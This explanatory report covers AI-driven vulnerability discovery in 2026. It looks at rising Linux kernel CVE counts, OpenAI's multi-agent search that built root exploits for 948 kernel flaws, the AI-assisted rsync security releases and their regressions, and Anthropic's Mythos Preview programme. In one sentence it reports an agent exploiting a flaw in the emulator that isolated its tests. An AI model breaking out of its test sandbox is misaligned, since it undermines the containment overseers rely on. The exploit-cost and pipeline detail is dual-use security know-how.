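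The CVE count at least doubled while the number of commits, which are individual changes to the code, stayed level, so the size of the release does not explain that jump. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) counted 14,344 commits. *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026) counted 14,251 for the next version and called this a fairly typical number.

| Version | Released | Commits | CVEs fixed, as read from the chart |
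|---|---|---|---|
| 6.19 | February 2026 | 14,344 | About 500 (average for 6.9 to 6.19) |
| 7.0 | April 2026 | 14,251 | 1,000 to 1,200 |
| 7.2 | August 2026 | Second-highest of any release | 1,500 to 2,000 |

Techstrong.it, citing LWN, describes 7.2 as the second-largest release in the kernel's history. Its size may explain a little more of its CVE count, but cannot explain most of it. At 6.19's rate of CVEs per commit, even 1,500 CVEs would have required about 43,000 commits, more than half the number the kernel's developers accepted in all of 2025.

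The kernel developer Tony Luck found that 29% of the commits in Linux 7.2 were tagged as fixes for earlier changes, a new high, according to the blog Hyrax. Direct evidence of AI's role in those fixes is patchy. Some CVE records include the detection method, and linux.org.ru cites four flaws in an Intel graphics driver that are credited to AI-assisted static analysis and were later confirmed by Intel's security staff. Four is very few compared with 1,500, but finders do not always record which tools they used.

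Developers can also add an "Assisted-by" tag to a commit if an AI tool helped with it. Corbet found only 31 of these tags in 7.0, although he thought developers often left them out. About 5% of commits in 7.2 had one, according to an LWN count reported by OMG! Ubuntu. Some of that growth probably reflects better labelling. More importantly, the tag doesn't reliably show whether AI found a flaw. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* describes people writing fixes for problems that AI tools had found, and a developer might not tag such a fix. Some tagged commits may also have nothing to do with security.

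The networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski gave one of the few estimates of AI's share. He estimated that AI had prompted between a third and a half of the 648 patches in one batch of networking changes for Linux 7.3, Tom's Hardware reported. But he was describing low-priority fixes, clean-ups and clarifications, many of which would never receive a CVE, so his estimate cannot be applied to the chart.

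In May 2026, a month after Linux 7.0 came out, Kroah-Hartman said he saw no "real uptick in our actual bug fixes", according to *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*. He thought the visible change was a fashion for naming bugs (Copy Fail, for example) and publishing exploits for them. His own chart later showed that 7.0 had at least twice the usual number of CVEs. Many of those fixes may not yet have been assigned CVE numbers in May.

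By then, Linus Torvalds had already written of "more patches than usual" in 7.0 and put it down to "probably" AI tooling, in a message quoted in LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc2* (2026). The total for 7.0 was ordinary, so he may have meant the weeks of testing before a release, when most of the changes are fixes. By 7.3 he was joking about such explanations. The second test version was unusually large, and TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* quotes him as saying that it might be random but that AI was "an easy thing to blame".

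If about 500 fixes per release would have earned CVEs anyway, Linux 7.2 had roughly 1,000 to 1,500 extra, or two-thirds to three-quarters of its total. AI is very probably responsible for most of these, since no other known change in early 2026 comes close to explaining such a large rise. The exact share is unknown. Some of the extra fixes came from the larger release, and some from people who started looking because others were finding so many flaws. But AI tools may also have found some of the usual 500.

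In a March 2026 thread started by the security journalist Hanno Böck, who posts as hanno (2026), somebody asked Kroah-Hartman whether older tools would eventually have found the same flaws. Someone, apparently Kroah-Hartman, guessed that they would not, since no other known tool had found them so far. That is persuasive for a flaw like the one in NFS, which fuzzers and static analysers had missed for many years, but much less so for mistakes made in the past few months, which those tools had barely had time to catch. In July, Kroah-Hartman wrote that developers would need "18 months at the least" to clear the backlog.

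## What did OpenAI's large-scale search of the Linux kernel show?

On 4 November 2026, while the kernel's developers were still working through that backlog, OpenAI announced that its agents had found 948 local privilege escalation flaws. "Local" means the attacker must already have an account on the machine, or at least be able to run a program there. Such a flaw lets the attacker take over the machine by gaining the powers of root, the account that can do anything on a Linux system.

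The agents built working exploits for all 948, which makes the findings firmer than a list of kernel CVEs, since a CVE doesn't require a working exploit. When OpenAI finished its analysis, developers had fixed only 61 of the 948 in mainline, the official kernel from which other versions derive.

### From 5,034 pieces of code to 948 flaws

*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes how the system divides the work among several groups of agents. "Scout" agents go through the kernel and choose the parts most worth examining. "Analyst" agents read those parts closely and flag anything suspicious. Other agents try to trigger each suspected flaw in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can crash without harming anything else. If that works, exploit-building agents try to use the flaw to gain root access. The system then drafts patches, and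 people review the results.

The fullest set of figures is in a report on the Russian site linux.org.ru, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026).

| Stage | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 5,034 | Pieces of code the agents chose to examine, about 2.8 million lines in all |
| Suspected | 2,308 | Possible flaws the agents noticed in that code |
| Reproduced | 1,724 | Flaws the agents triggered on a test machine |
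| Exploited | 1,169 | Working exploits that gave root, some of them for the same flaw |
| Distinct | 948 | Separate flaws behind those exploits |
| Patch drafted | 948 | Repairs the agents wrote |
| Merged | 61 | Flaws that anyone had fixed in mainline |

The agents reproduced about 75% of the 2,308 suspected flaws. Heelan's ratio of right to wrong answers with o3 was about 1 to 50, but that counted everything the model wrote, while the 2,308 includes only the suspicions that the analyst agents passed on. Heelan also had to read the wrong answers himself, whereas here the agents ruled out most of them by running tests. Some of the 584 suspected flaws that the agents could not reproduce may still be real.

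Of the 1,724 reproduced flaws, 948 (55%) gave root access. The true share may be higher. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026), OpenAI got from 1,169 exploits to 948 flaws by comparing variants and the repairs they needed. If the 1,724 still contain duplicates of that sort, it is fairer to compare them with the 1,169 exploits, which raises the share to about 68%. Counting flaws by repair is sensible in any case, and close to the CVE Program's own rule.

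The agents also produced 291 demonstrations that leak information the user should not see. Fikar's *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* gives 219, probably because two digits were swapped. The agents could trigger the remaining few hundred faults but not use them for either purpose. Some of these may be ordinary bugs under the kernel's rules.

The first reader to comment on OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) asked how many of the 948 exploits the AI had hallucinated. It probably hallucinated few, if any, because an exploit, unlike the fake SQLite advisories, has to gain root on a running machine. But passing that test does not always prove that the flaw is in the kernel. OpenNET reports that in one case an agent exploited a flaw in the emulator that isolated its tests.

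The run covered only 7% of the kernel, so 948 is not an estimate of how many such flaws Linux contains. Multiplying by 14 wouldn't give an estimate either, because the scouts picked the code that seemed likely to have the most flaws. The remaining 93% presumably has fewer flaws per line, but no one has published a figure for how many fewer. Another run over the same 7% might also find flaws that this one missed.

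### Why only 21 exploits worked in Google's test setting

OpenAI tested the exploits on an ordinary desktop version of Linux with its standard protections turned on. Some of these protections prevent the kernel from running code or reading data in a user's program by mistake. Another loads the kernel at a random place in memory, so an attacker does not know where its code and data are. According to Radar Digital, OpenAI did not weaken the system to make the task easier. The 948 flaws are therefore in a system close to what people install.

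The numbers were far smaller in the setting that Google uses for kernelCTF, a competition in which researchers show that they can exploit the Linux kernel. OpenNET reports that 21 of the privilege-escalation exploits worked there, about 2% of the 948, as did 25 of the information leaks.

Google's setting has a smaller attack surface, which means that an ordinary user can reach less of the kernel's code. For example, a desktop system may load the code for an old network protocol as soon as any user's program asks for it, and every user can then reach a flaw in that code. If the owner has removed the protocol, nobody can use the flaw on that machine, although it is still in the kernel's source code. Many of the 948 are probably in optional code of this kind, as many recent kernel CVEs reportedly are. However, OpenNET does not explain why the other 927 failed, and an exploit can also fail because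 its author built it for a different system. With more work, the agents might have got some of the 927 to succeed, so the number that could succeed may be well above the 21 demonstrated.

The gap matters for judging how dangerous the findings are. On a university server that runs a standard distribution and has hundreds of student accounts, any of the 948 that the server's settings leave exposed could let a student take over the machine. On a server stripped down to what its owner needs, nearly all of them may be harmless. A laptop with one user is somewhere in between. Its owner already has full control, so a flaw matters mainly if an attacker has already got a malicious program running by some other means. As OpenAI describes them, none of the 948 lets a stranger break in over the network unaided. Carlini's NFS flaw did, and that was its more alarming feature.

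The findings still matter despite the 2% figure. By the time of OpenNET's report, competitors had demonstrated 26 privilege-escalation exploits at kernelCTF in 2026. OpenAI's system produced nearly as many in one run, as part of a search that was not limited to that target. An attacker also needs only one working exploit. The result supports removing unneeded kernel features more than it supports ignoring the flaws in them.

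### What $1,280 per flaw covers

OpenAI put the cost of the run at $1.2 million, which news reports give more exactly as $1.21 million. OpenAI divided the full cost, including failed attempts, by the 948 flaws that agents used to get root. That gives about $1,280 per flaw, the figure in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026). Spread over all 1,724 reproduced flaws, the cost is about $700 each.

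Building a successful exploit cost $359 on average, according to linux.org.ru. So most of the money went on other work, such as choosing code, reading it, testing suspicions and writing patches. The low price is worrying for defenders, because an attacker who learns of a flaw from a public discussion can skip the expensive search and pay only for the exploit.

The $1.2 million is an API cost, the price of the model's work if bought request by request. It excludes the salaries of the engineers who built the system, the cost of training the model, and human review, which could be expensive. If an engineer took four hours to check each exploit and its patch, at a hypothetical $100 an hour, checking all 948 would take about 3,800 hours, or about two years for one person. That would cost roughly $380,000, nearly a third of the API cost.

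OpenAI's figure also leaves out the time maintainers spend understanding each flaw, deciding whether the patch is right and dealing with any regression it causes. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announced the programme that includes the kernel search, acknowledges that maintainers already have more reports than they can comfortably sort through. Security engineers in the programme review findings first to reduce that burden.

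OpenNET compares the $1,279 with the $20,000 to $70,000 that the hacking contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN pay for one exploit of this type, and calculates that OpenAI's cost was 16 to 55 times lower. This comparison makes the AI system look better than it should. Organisers set prizes to attract good entries, so a prize may be far above or below what the work cost. The contests also choose the target, whereas OpenAI's agents could succeed anywhere in 2.8 million lines of code.

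If we count only the 21 exploits that worked under kernelCTF's restrictions, the same calculation gives a much higher cost of about $58,000 each, which is within the contests' price range. This overstates the cost, because it treats the other 927 results as worthless, but it shows how much the cost of an exploit depends on the machine it has to work on. OpenAI's figures are good evidence that finding a way to gain root on a standard desktop has become cheap, but much weaker evidence about the cost of breaking into a locked-down machine.

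### What changed between July and October

OpenAI ran a similar search in July 2026 with its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The search found 166 distinct privilege-escalation flaws and cost $513,690, Radar Digital reports.

| Run | API cost | Flaws giving root | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | $513,690 | 166 | About $3,100 |
| October 2026 | About $1.21 million | 948 | About $1,280 |

The October run found 5.7 times as many flaws as the earlier run, but OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much on it. If the number of flaws had risen in proportion to spending, the agents would have found about 390. They found more than twice that, even though developers had been repairing the kernel for another three months and the easiest flaws should have become scarcer.

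Stronger models most likely explain most of the improvement. OpenAI's publication includes the heading "Stronger models find more vulnerabilities", and Carlini's comparison of Anthropic's models on the kernel suggested the same. Other changes may also have contributed, because Linux.org.ru calls the July system analogous to the later one, and the agents may have divided the work differently or covered a different amount of code. The cost comparison also depends on the price OpenAI set for each model's use.

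Reports disagree about which model OpenAI used in October. Radar Digital, Kovacs and linux.org.ru describe it as an unreleased model specialised in cybersecurity, and OpenAI calls it only "our cyber model" in its summary. Fikar identifies it as GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenNET attributes the work to both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. In *GPT-6 Cyber*, Stegmüller connects the 948 flaws with OpenAI's introduction of a model of that name.

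GPT-6 Cyber is the best guess for the model OpenAI used. It fits the description of a model that was unreleased at the time, and Stegmüller's report is about the model itself. OpenNET and Fikar may have mistakenly given the names of older models that OpenAI compared with the new one. The name has some practical importance because, if the model was an older one, many of OpenAI's customers may already have been able to run a similar search in October. An unreleased model would have given kernel developers at least a short head start.

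OpenAI also looked closely at a sample of 166 exploits and identified at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted. (The sample is the same size as the July total, so these may be the July exploits.) OpenAI has withheld the details for security reasons. The finding suggests that these systems can do more than repeat published methods, which is commonly doubted, though the experts cannot rule out that somebody else has used the techniques in secret.

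### How many of the flaws were new?

The run and its analysis took ten days. By the end, developers had fixed 61 of the flaws in mainline and had patches on the way for another 43. A further 299, or 32% of the total, were under public discussion. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, gives this share as a third.

These numbers include the work of people unconnected to OpenAI, so they don't measure how many flaws OpenAI got fixed or how many were already known. A flaw could be under discussion because another researcher had found it first, or because OpenAI had reported it a few days earlier. The second explanation is quite plausible because, under the kernel's rules, reporters should treat a flaw found with AI as public from the start.

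The three groups contain at most 403 of the 948 flaws, assuming no overlap, so roughly 545 or more had left no public trace. More than half of the flaws were therefore probably new to the developers, or at least to anyone reading their public discussions. The developers could have known about some of these from private reports, which would reduce the number that were new to them.

Some of the 403 were almost certainly independent discoveries, which fits the kernel security team's experience of duplicate finds.

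### A drafted patch is not a fix

OpenAI's summary carefully states that the system "validated and generated patches for 948" vulnerabilities. Several news reports made a stronger claim. Fadilpašić's headline says the model found and patched the flaws, and Leong wrote that the experiment "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 of them. OpenAI's title, *A thousand fewer paths to root*, encourages the same misunderstanding, because a patch removes a path to root only on machines where it has been installed.

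By early November, repairs had been merged for 61 of the 948 findings, or 6%. Another 43 repairs were on the way, which would bring the share to 11%. These percentages overstate OpenAI's contribution, because other people wrote some of the patches. But ten days is very little time for kernel developers to deal with hundreds of reports, so the low figure is almost no evidence of the quality of the AI's patches. A count of how many patches the maintainers accepted unchanged, corrected or rejected would be much more useful.

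The news reports contain no such count. According to linux.org.ru, OpenAI had sent maintainers "hundreds" of reports and patches, starting with the most serious flaws, and was still checking the rest before sending them gradually. OpenNET describes a final stage in which a person checked every exploit and patch. Many patches were still awaiting review, so this probably describes the procedure and doesn't mean that people had already checked all 948.

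The available sources contain little about how the kernel's developers received the work. OpenAI's publication has a section headed "Maintainers are moving quickly to patch vulnerabilities", but the reports by linux.org.ru, OpenNET, Radar Digital and Fikar quote no kernel developers. The 61 repairs show that developers accepted at least some of the flaws as real, whoever reported them first.

OpenAI had good reason to send the patches in stages. If it had sent all 948 at once, maintainers would have received, in a few days, roughly half to two-thirds as many security fixes as went into the whole of Linux 7.2. But each flaw held back for review stays unfixed for longer, and somebody else may find it in the meantime.

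## What happened when rsync's maintainer used AI to secure it?

The Linux kernel has many maintainers to share the work of handling security reports. At rsync, much of that work fell to one retired programmer, Andrew Tridgell, who co-created rsync and also created the file-sharing program Samba. By the spring of 2026, he was receiving more security reports than he could handle, many of them AI-generated. He turned to AI tools for help, though he wrote in a blog post quoted by the technology site OSnews that he would rather have been sailing.

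### Six CVEs and some broken backups

Rsync had two security releases that spring, about three weeks apart. According to the announcement by rsync (2026) on 28 April, version 3.4.2 contained eight security-related items, none of them critical. One of the flaws already had a CVE number, and the developers complained that whoever obtained it had exaggerated the flaw and not told them first.

Version 3.4.3 followed on 20 May and fixed six CVEs (Tridgell, 2026, *rsync 3.4.3 released*). The most severe, which scored 8.1, let someone with access to an rsync server read parts of the server's memory, which could include passwords. Three of the six affected only servers with unusual settings.

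Two of those three were symlink races. A symlink is a file that points to another place on the disk. Rsync checked that a folder was inside the area it was allowed to use, but another user of the machine could swap the folder for a symlink just before rsync wrote to it, sending the data outside that area. The repaired version has the operating system reject any path that leads out of the permitted area, on systems that can do this.

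This protection also blocked some legitimate backups. Many people use rsync to create a new backup folder every night, and save time by having it compare each file with the previous night's copy and transfer only what has changed. The path to the older folder may go up one level and then down into a neighbouring folder, and an intruder would also try to leave the permitted area by going up a level. According to rsync's later release notes, version 3.4.3 rejected such paths on servers with the setting that the symlink races depended on. The people whose backups failed for this reason were among those the fix was meant to protect.

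According to the notes, some interrupted transfers also failed with a false error when users tried to resume them, and rsync would no longer compile on some older Linux systems.

### "Tridge and claude"

In a complaint that fooker posted, a developer reported that incremental backups had stopped working under rsync 3.4.3 but worked again under 3.4.1. The developer then checked the source code's history and found 36 commits by "tridge and claude" since 3.4.1.

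Fewer than half of the commits since 3.4.1 credit Claude, although an online summary of the complaint turned it into a claim that Claude had worked on all of them. A statistical analysis, *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* (2026), counts 84 commits in versions 3.4.2 and 3.4.3 together, 37 of which credit Claude. In 3.4.3 alone, 28 of 34 do, so the critics were right that most of the commits in the release that broke their backups credited Claude.

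On 30 May someone opened an issue on rsync's GitHub page, using an obscene title to ask the developers not to "vibe" code the software. Vibe coding means letting an AI write code and accepting it without close review. The issue contained a screenshot of a critical social media post and no bug report. It drew 329 comments within days, including drawings of violence against the maintainer. The argument spread to the programmers' forums Hacker News and Lobsters.

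Some of the hostility began before the broken backups. In *tar*, a blog post dated 28 March, DeVault (2026) had already called rsync "slop" and recommended an older program instead.

The critics also had substantial arguments. OSnews reported that rsync had around 65,000 lines of code and that recent changes had added 16,000 lines and removed 6,000 within a few weeks, almost all of it AI-generated. Many users considered rsync finished and wanted it to keep working exactly as before, and every change put that at risk. A commenter in an online thread noted that rsync had received about as many commits in two months as in the previous two years.

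These totals exaggerate the change to the program people run, because much of the new code seems to be tests. mort96 objected that Claude's name was also on the commits that had nothing to do with testing, and the counts for 3.4.3 make that plausible. mort96 was also alarmed that Tridgell had used Claude to rewrite the tests in Python and had deleted the old ones. The old tests were evidence, independent of any AI, that rsync still behaved as it used to. If the same model helps write both the program and its tests, it can make the same wrong assumption in both, and the tests will then pass despite the error.

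the_strange, who writes Python for a living, called the new tests "slop" and cited a write-up complaining that they used a home-made framework. Even if that is fair, badly written tests do not run on users' machines and cannot break a backup. At worst they fail to catch a fault in the program. The rewrite also has a higher number on GitHub than some of the bug reports about 3.4.3, which suggests that it came after that release and played no part in letting its faults through.

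### Tridgell's reply

Tridgell answered in the blog post "rsync and outrage". According to Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.4.3 Regressions Trigger Debate Over AI-Assisted Code*, he confirmed that Claude had helped with parts of the new test suite and said he had cross-checked the work with OpenAI's programming agent Codex and Google's Gemini. He rejected the charge of vibe coding, saying that he had 40 years' experience as a software engineer and had designed the test suite and planned how to validate it before leaving the "grunt work" to the AI tools. He said he had then reviewed every part himself and run the tests many times on automated systems.

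In the passage that OSnews quotes, Tridgell describes work that went beyond writing new tests. He wanted to check which parts of the code the tests reached, run the tests on more kinds of system, find security flaws before other people did, and add extra layers of protection. He called this a huge amount of work and said he had used several AI tools to help and had "absolutely no regrets about doing that".

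Tridgell accepted that 3.4.3 had broken some people's set-ups. According to Linuxiac, he had concentrated on security for that release. The affected uses were valid but uncommon, and neither the existing tests nor his own manual testing had covered them. Putting security first is reasonable when the alternative is to leave a known flaw open on servers that strangers can reach. But Tridgell did not knowingly sacrifice these backups to fix the flaws, since nothing in his testing had shown that they would fail. That gap in the tests existed before he used Claude.

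Some of Tridgell's supporters were also worried. In a gregkh thread, K. Ryabitsev thanked Tridgell for speaking up and agreed with him about how much software engineering had changed. But Ryabitsev thought the industry was becoming dangerously dependent on a few companies' AI systems for code that developers don't have time to understand fully.

### What a credit line proves

The commits that caused the row carry a line naming Claude as a co-author. One of them, *zero all new memory from allocations* (Tridgell, 2026), dated 22 April, makes rsync fill each newly reserved block of memory with zeros, so that a mistake elsewhere in the program does less unpredictable damage. It adds three lines, removes three and credits Claude Opus 4.6. The change went out in version 3.4.2, and the developers removed it in June after a bug report. GodelNumbering used the change as an example of what goes wrong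 with AI-written code. The release notes don't describe the problem, but filling very large blocks with zeros takes time.

This is probably the best-documented case of a change with Claude's name on it that had to be undone, but the credit line does not show whether Claude or Tridgell had the idea. Human programmers often zero memory for the same reason. The same line could appear on a commit that Claude wrote entirely or on one that a person wrote and Claude only corrected.

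A missing credit line is also weak evidence that no AI was used. In logicprog's Hacker News thread *Did Claude increase bugs in rsync?*, the commenter aesthesia asked whether earlier releases might contain unlabelled AI-written commits. The kernel's "Assisted-by" tag has the same weakness. AI may therefore have written more or less of rsync's code than the 37 labelled commits suggest.

### Did the bug rate go up?

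*Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* appeared in June, a few weeks after 3.4.3, in response to forum users who had asked for a chart of bugs per release. It calculates the number of reported bugs per ten commits in each release, using reports from GitHub, rsync's older bug database and its mailing list. It counts most bugs against the release that was newest when they were reported. The results for the last four releases in the data are below.

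| Version | Bugs | Commits | Commits crediting Claude | Bugs per ten commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4.0 | 6 | 60 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3.4.1 | 102 | 9 | 0 | 113.33 |
| 3.4.2 | 4 | 50 | 9 | 0.80 |
| 3.4.3 | 23 | 34 | 28 | 6.76 |

The two releases with Claude's name in them average 3.78 bugs per ten commits, and the 35 earlier releases average 7.59. To see whether 3.78 was unusual, the author ran a permutation test, comparing it with the average for every possible pair of earlier releases. Of these 595 pairs, 271 (46%) had an average as high or higher, so chance could plausibly explain the Claude pair's result. The author concluded that the Claude releases were statistically indistinguishable from the others.

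Nine earlier releases had higher rates than 3.4.3, which refutes the claim that it was uniquely bad, but the figures don't show that Claude was harmless. On Hacker News, runarberg objected that failing to find a difference is not the same as showing there is none. Another user thought "can't tell yet" would have been a fine conclusion.

The test could hardly have given any other result with these data. Version 3.4.1 has such a high rate that every pair containing it averages more than 56, and those pairs make up over 5% of the total. A result usually counts as unusual if chance would produce it less than one time in twenty. To meet that standard, the Claude pair would have needed to average about 57, which is 15 times its actual rate and would have taken roughly 380 bug reports against 3.4.3. Without 3.4.1, the Claude pair would still have needed an average of about 12.

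The extreme figure for 3.4.1 is mostly an artifact of the method, as aesthesia pointed out. The developers released 3.4.1 one day after 3.4.0, to repair what 3.4.0 had broken. It then remained the newest version for more than a year, so the method counted nearly all the bugs found in that time against it, whichever release had introduced them. The nine commits in 3.4.1 are very unlikely to have caused 102 bugs, although the analysis presents it as a badly broken release that nobody complained about because there was no AI to blame.

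The outlier also distorts the comparison of averages. The median for earlier releases was 1.67 bugs per ten commits. Version 3.4.3 had about four times that rate, and 3.4.2 had about half. Averaging the two hides the high rate in 3.4.3, the release that drew the complaints.

Uneven reporting affects the figures in both directions. Version 3.4.3 had only a few weeks to collect its 23 bugs, while some older releases had months or years. But hundreds of angry people were examining 3.4.3, and they found faults that had been in rsync for a long time. Version 3.4.2 looks better than it should because it was the newest release for just 22 days. For example, the report about zeroed memory seems to have arrived after 3.4.3 came out, so the method would count it against 3.4.3 even though the change was in 3.4.2.

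Counting commits is also a problem because a commit can be anything from a corrected typo to a rewrite of the code that opens files, and a release with many small test commits will look better than it is. The author acknowledged that the measure ignores how complex a commit is and how serious a bug is, but defended it as a fair response to an equally blunt accusation. The measure can show whether something has gone obviously and dramatically wrong, but it can't detect a moderate increase in bugs, which is the more likely harm.

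### More flaws found, more changes made

The Lobsters user jbert proposed a different explanation, which the analysis quotes and adopts. Language models had uncovered more security flaws, so Tridgell had to make more changes than usual, and more changes brought more regressions. If so, AI contributed to the broken backups by finding flaws, and the result would have been much the same whoever wrote the fixes.

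Rsync's own history offers some support for this. Researchers at Google and one other person reported the six CVEs fixed in 3.4.0, and the release has no commits crediting Claude. The release still broke enough to need a repair the next day. One of its security fixes also made rsync reject some harmless symlinks, and the developers did not correct that until 3.4.3. Restricting which files a program may open is risky because people arrange their files in ways the programmer never thought of.

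Ubuntu's developers backported the security fixes to two older rsync versions, 3.2.7 and 3.4.1. That update also introduced "multiple regressions", according to Ubuntu's *USN-8349-2* (2026), which repaired them on 8 June. Unless the developers made separate mistakes in adapting the fixes, at least some of the faults came from the fixes themselves and not from the other recent changes to rsync.

However, the number of changes can't be the whole explanation. Version 3.4.3 had fewer commits than 3.4.2 and nearly six times as many reported bugs. It differed in the kind of change, since so many of its repairs altered how rsync handles file paths. Jbert's account also doesn't show whether Tridgell would have made fewer mistakes without Claude. Claude probably contributed to some of the repairs that caused problems, given how many commits in 3.4.3 credit it. Only six commits in that release don't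 credit Claude, which is too few for a useful comparison even if someone traced every bug to the commit that caused it.

The most likely explanation is that a rush of security work in a delicate part of the program caused most of the regressions, and AI-generated reports caused much of the rush. Whether Claude's help made the repairs better or worse is unknown.

### Version 3.5.0 and its 33 CVEs

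Tridgell released version 3.4.4 on 8 June to fix the regressions, and apologised for them. In *rsync 3.4.4 released, regression fixes*, Tridgell (2026) also announced patch sets for 3.2.7 and 3.4.1, so that distributions would not have to adapt the fixes themselves. He warned that many more security fixes were coming and set up a private mailing list for volunteers to test them first. New members needed someone he trusted to vouch for them, because they would see flaws that were still secret.

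Those fixes arrived in version 3.5.0 on 12 August. Tridgell again supplied patches for the two older versions, which he had sent privately to the distributions a week earlier (Tridgell, 2026, *rsync 3.5.0 released with fixes for 33 CVEs*). The release notes, as copied by FreeBSD, another operating system, list one of the 33 flaws as critical, 17 as high severity and 15 as medium. The critical one let a stranger fake a network address to get past a server's list of blocked or permitted machines, but only if the owner had switched on a setting meant for servers behind a proxy. Eleven of the 33 were further cases of rsync following a symlink that another user had planted.

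By then six people had joined the group that runs the project, and they helped Tridgell by sorting reports, writing tests and reviewing changes. They also drafted guidelines for telling a security flaw from expected behaviour, a distinction the release notes describe as surprisingly difficult in some cases. For instance, if an administrator tells rsync to follow symlinks, following one to an unwelcome place may be expected behaviour.

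Every security fix in 3.5.0 comes with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. This is good evidence that each fix has some effect on the flaw it targets, and the test will fail again if a later change brings the flaw back. But these tests don't check that legitimate uses still work. A test for the symlink races would have passed on 3.4.3 while people's nightly backups were failing.

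### How many of the flaws did AI find?

Nobody has published a count of how many of the 33 flaws were found with AI. The release notes attribute the discoveries to an audit of rsync's own code, a round of fuzzing and reports from outside researchers. They credit people by name but don't record which tools those people used.

Only one entry mentions an AI company. Filipe Casal, of the security firm Trail of Bits, reported, fixed and tested a flaw "in collaboration with OpenAI" under Patch the Planet, the programme that also includes OpenAI's kernel search. The flaw let a user make an rsync server start far too many threads at once. The notes also credit Casal with a "huge trove" of tests and security reports, so the programme probably contributed more than this one CVE.

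The notes hint at how some of the other flaws were found. Greg Kroah-Hartman reported five cases of memory corruption found by fuzzing. AI may have helped find them, since people now use language models to build fuzzers. A user publicly reported another flaw in 2021 as a speed problem, and in 2026 a contributor, Stuart Inglis, recognised that it was also a security problem. About a dozen entries name no finder and presumably come from the project's own audit. Tridgell's reply to his critics suggests that he used AI tools in that kind of search, but it doesn't identify the flaws they found.

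It is also unclear how many of the six CVEs in 3.4.3 were found with AI. One credit goes to Aisle Research, part of a company that builds AI tools for finding flaws, and the others go to individuals. AI probably found a good share of the 39 flaws in the two releases, given how many reports Tridgell said were AI-generated. But some of those reports were poor and led to no CVE, so the share of reports that were AI-generated is not a reliable estimate of the share of real flaws that AI found.

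### The autumn releases

Version 3.5.0 broke things too, despite the private testing. Debian added three patches for regressions before shipping it, although two of them, judging by their names, concern building and testing the program. In a notice to users, Debian warned of several deliberate changes in behaviour and one further regression. People who used a common shell shortcut to pass rsync a list of files to skip got an error that the list did not exist.

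Version 3.5.1 fixed that fault and several others in September. According to Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.5.1 Fixes Path Regressions, Adds Protocol 33* (2026), rsync could again reach a folder through a symlink if the user had named that path explicitly, but it kept its restrictions on paths it found itself. This rule is more precise than the one in 3.5.0, because an attacker can plant a symlink for rsync to find but does not usually choose what the user types.

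The developers also partly reversed a change to the limit on how much memory rsync may reserve at once. Setting the limit to zero used to switch it off. The developers treated this as a security flaw and made version 3.5.0 reject zero, which broke some people's existing commands. Version 3.5.1 accepts zero again, but treats it as the highest limit allowed.

Rsync 3.5.2 came out in early November and fixed one more CVE. The flaw let anyone, even without an account, keep a public rsync server's processor busy with useless calculations (Pogorelec, *Open-source file sync tool rsync 3.5.2 fixes a CPU exhaustion flaw*, 2026). It affected every earlier version and scored 8.7 on the newest CVSS scale, though it put no data at risk. The release also fixed many ordinary bugs, including one that could make an interrupted transfer write its last piece of data twice (Linuxiac, *Rsync 3.5.2 Fixes Security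 Vulnerability, Improves Interrupted Transfers*, 2026).

The new CVE was in the function that Inglis had repaired for 3.5.0 by limiting how many possible matches rsync examines at each point in a file. The limit blocked one way of overloading the server but left another. It also seems to have made transfers less efficient for ordinary users, since Linuxiac reports that rsync could reach the limit in large, repetitive files and miss data that it did not need to send again. The release notes credit the 3.5.0 repair to Inglis and do not mention AI. If he used none, a person working on this code produced the same two problems that critics had blamed on Claude: an incomplete fix and a side effect on ordinary use.

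## How do AI companies pass their findings on to open-source projects?

OpenAI's Patch the Planet, which helped rsync, sends security engineers to a project along with the AI's findings. Anthropic's programme, the other large one, has reported more flaws to many more projects. Google's Big Sleep, which found the SQLite flaws, works on a smaller scale. Models now produce suspected flaws much faster than people can check them, so maintainers' experience depends heavily on who handles a finding before it reaches them.

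### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried this kind of work with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws that developers fixed in 2025.

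Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs in all, and every one was real. Only 22 counted as vulnerabilities, so most were presumably ordinary bugs. A standard tool can detect memory errors like these automatically, and the model's wrong guesses never reached Mozilla, which helps explain the perfect score. Flaws that don't corrupt memory are harder to confirm with such a tool.

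On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to look for a way into a machine overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair the most important software before models with similar abilities became widely available.

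Glasswing partners mostly search their own software, so the same organisation finds and fixes the flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic put the partners' total at more than 10,000 high or critical flaws after one month. Hardly any of the details were public, so outsiders could not verify that total.

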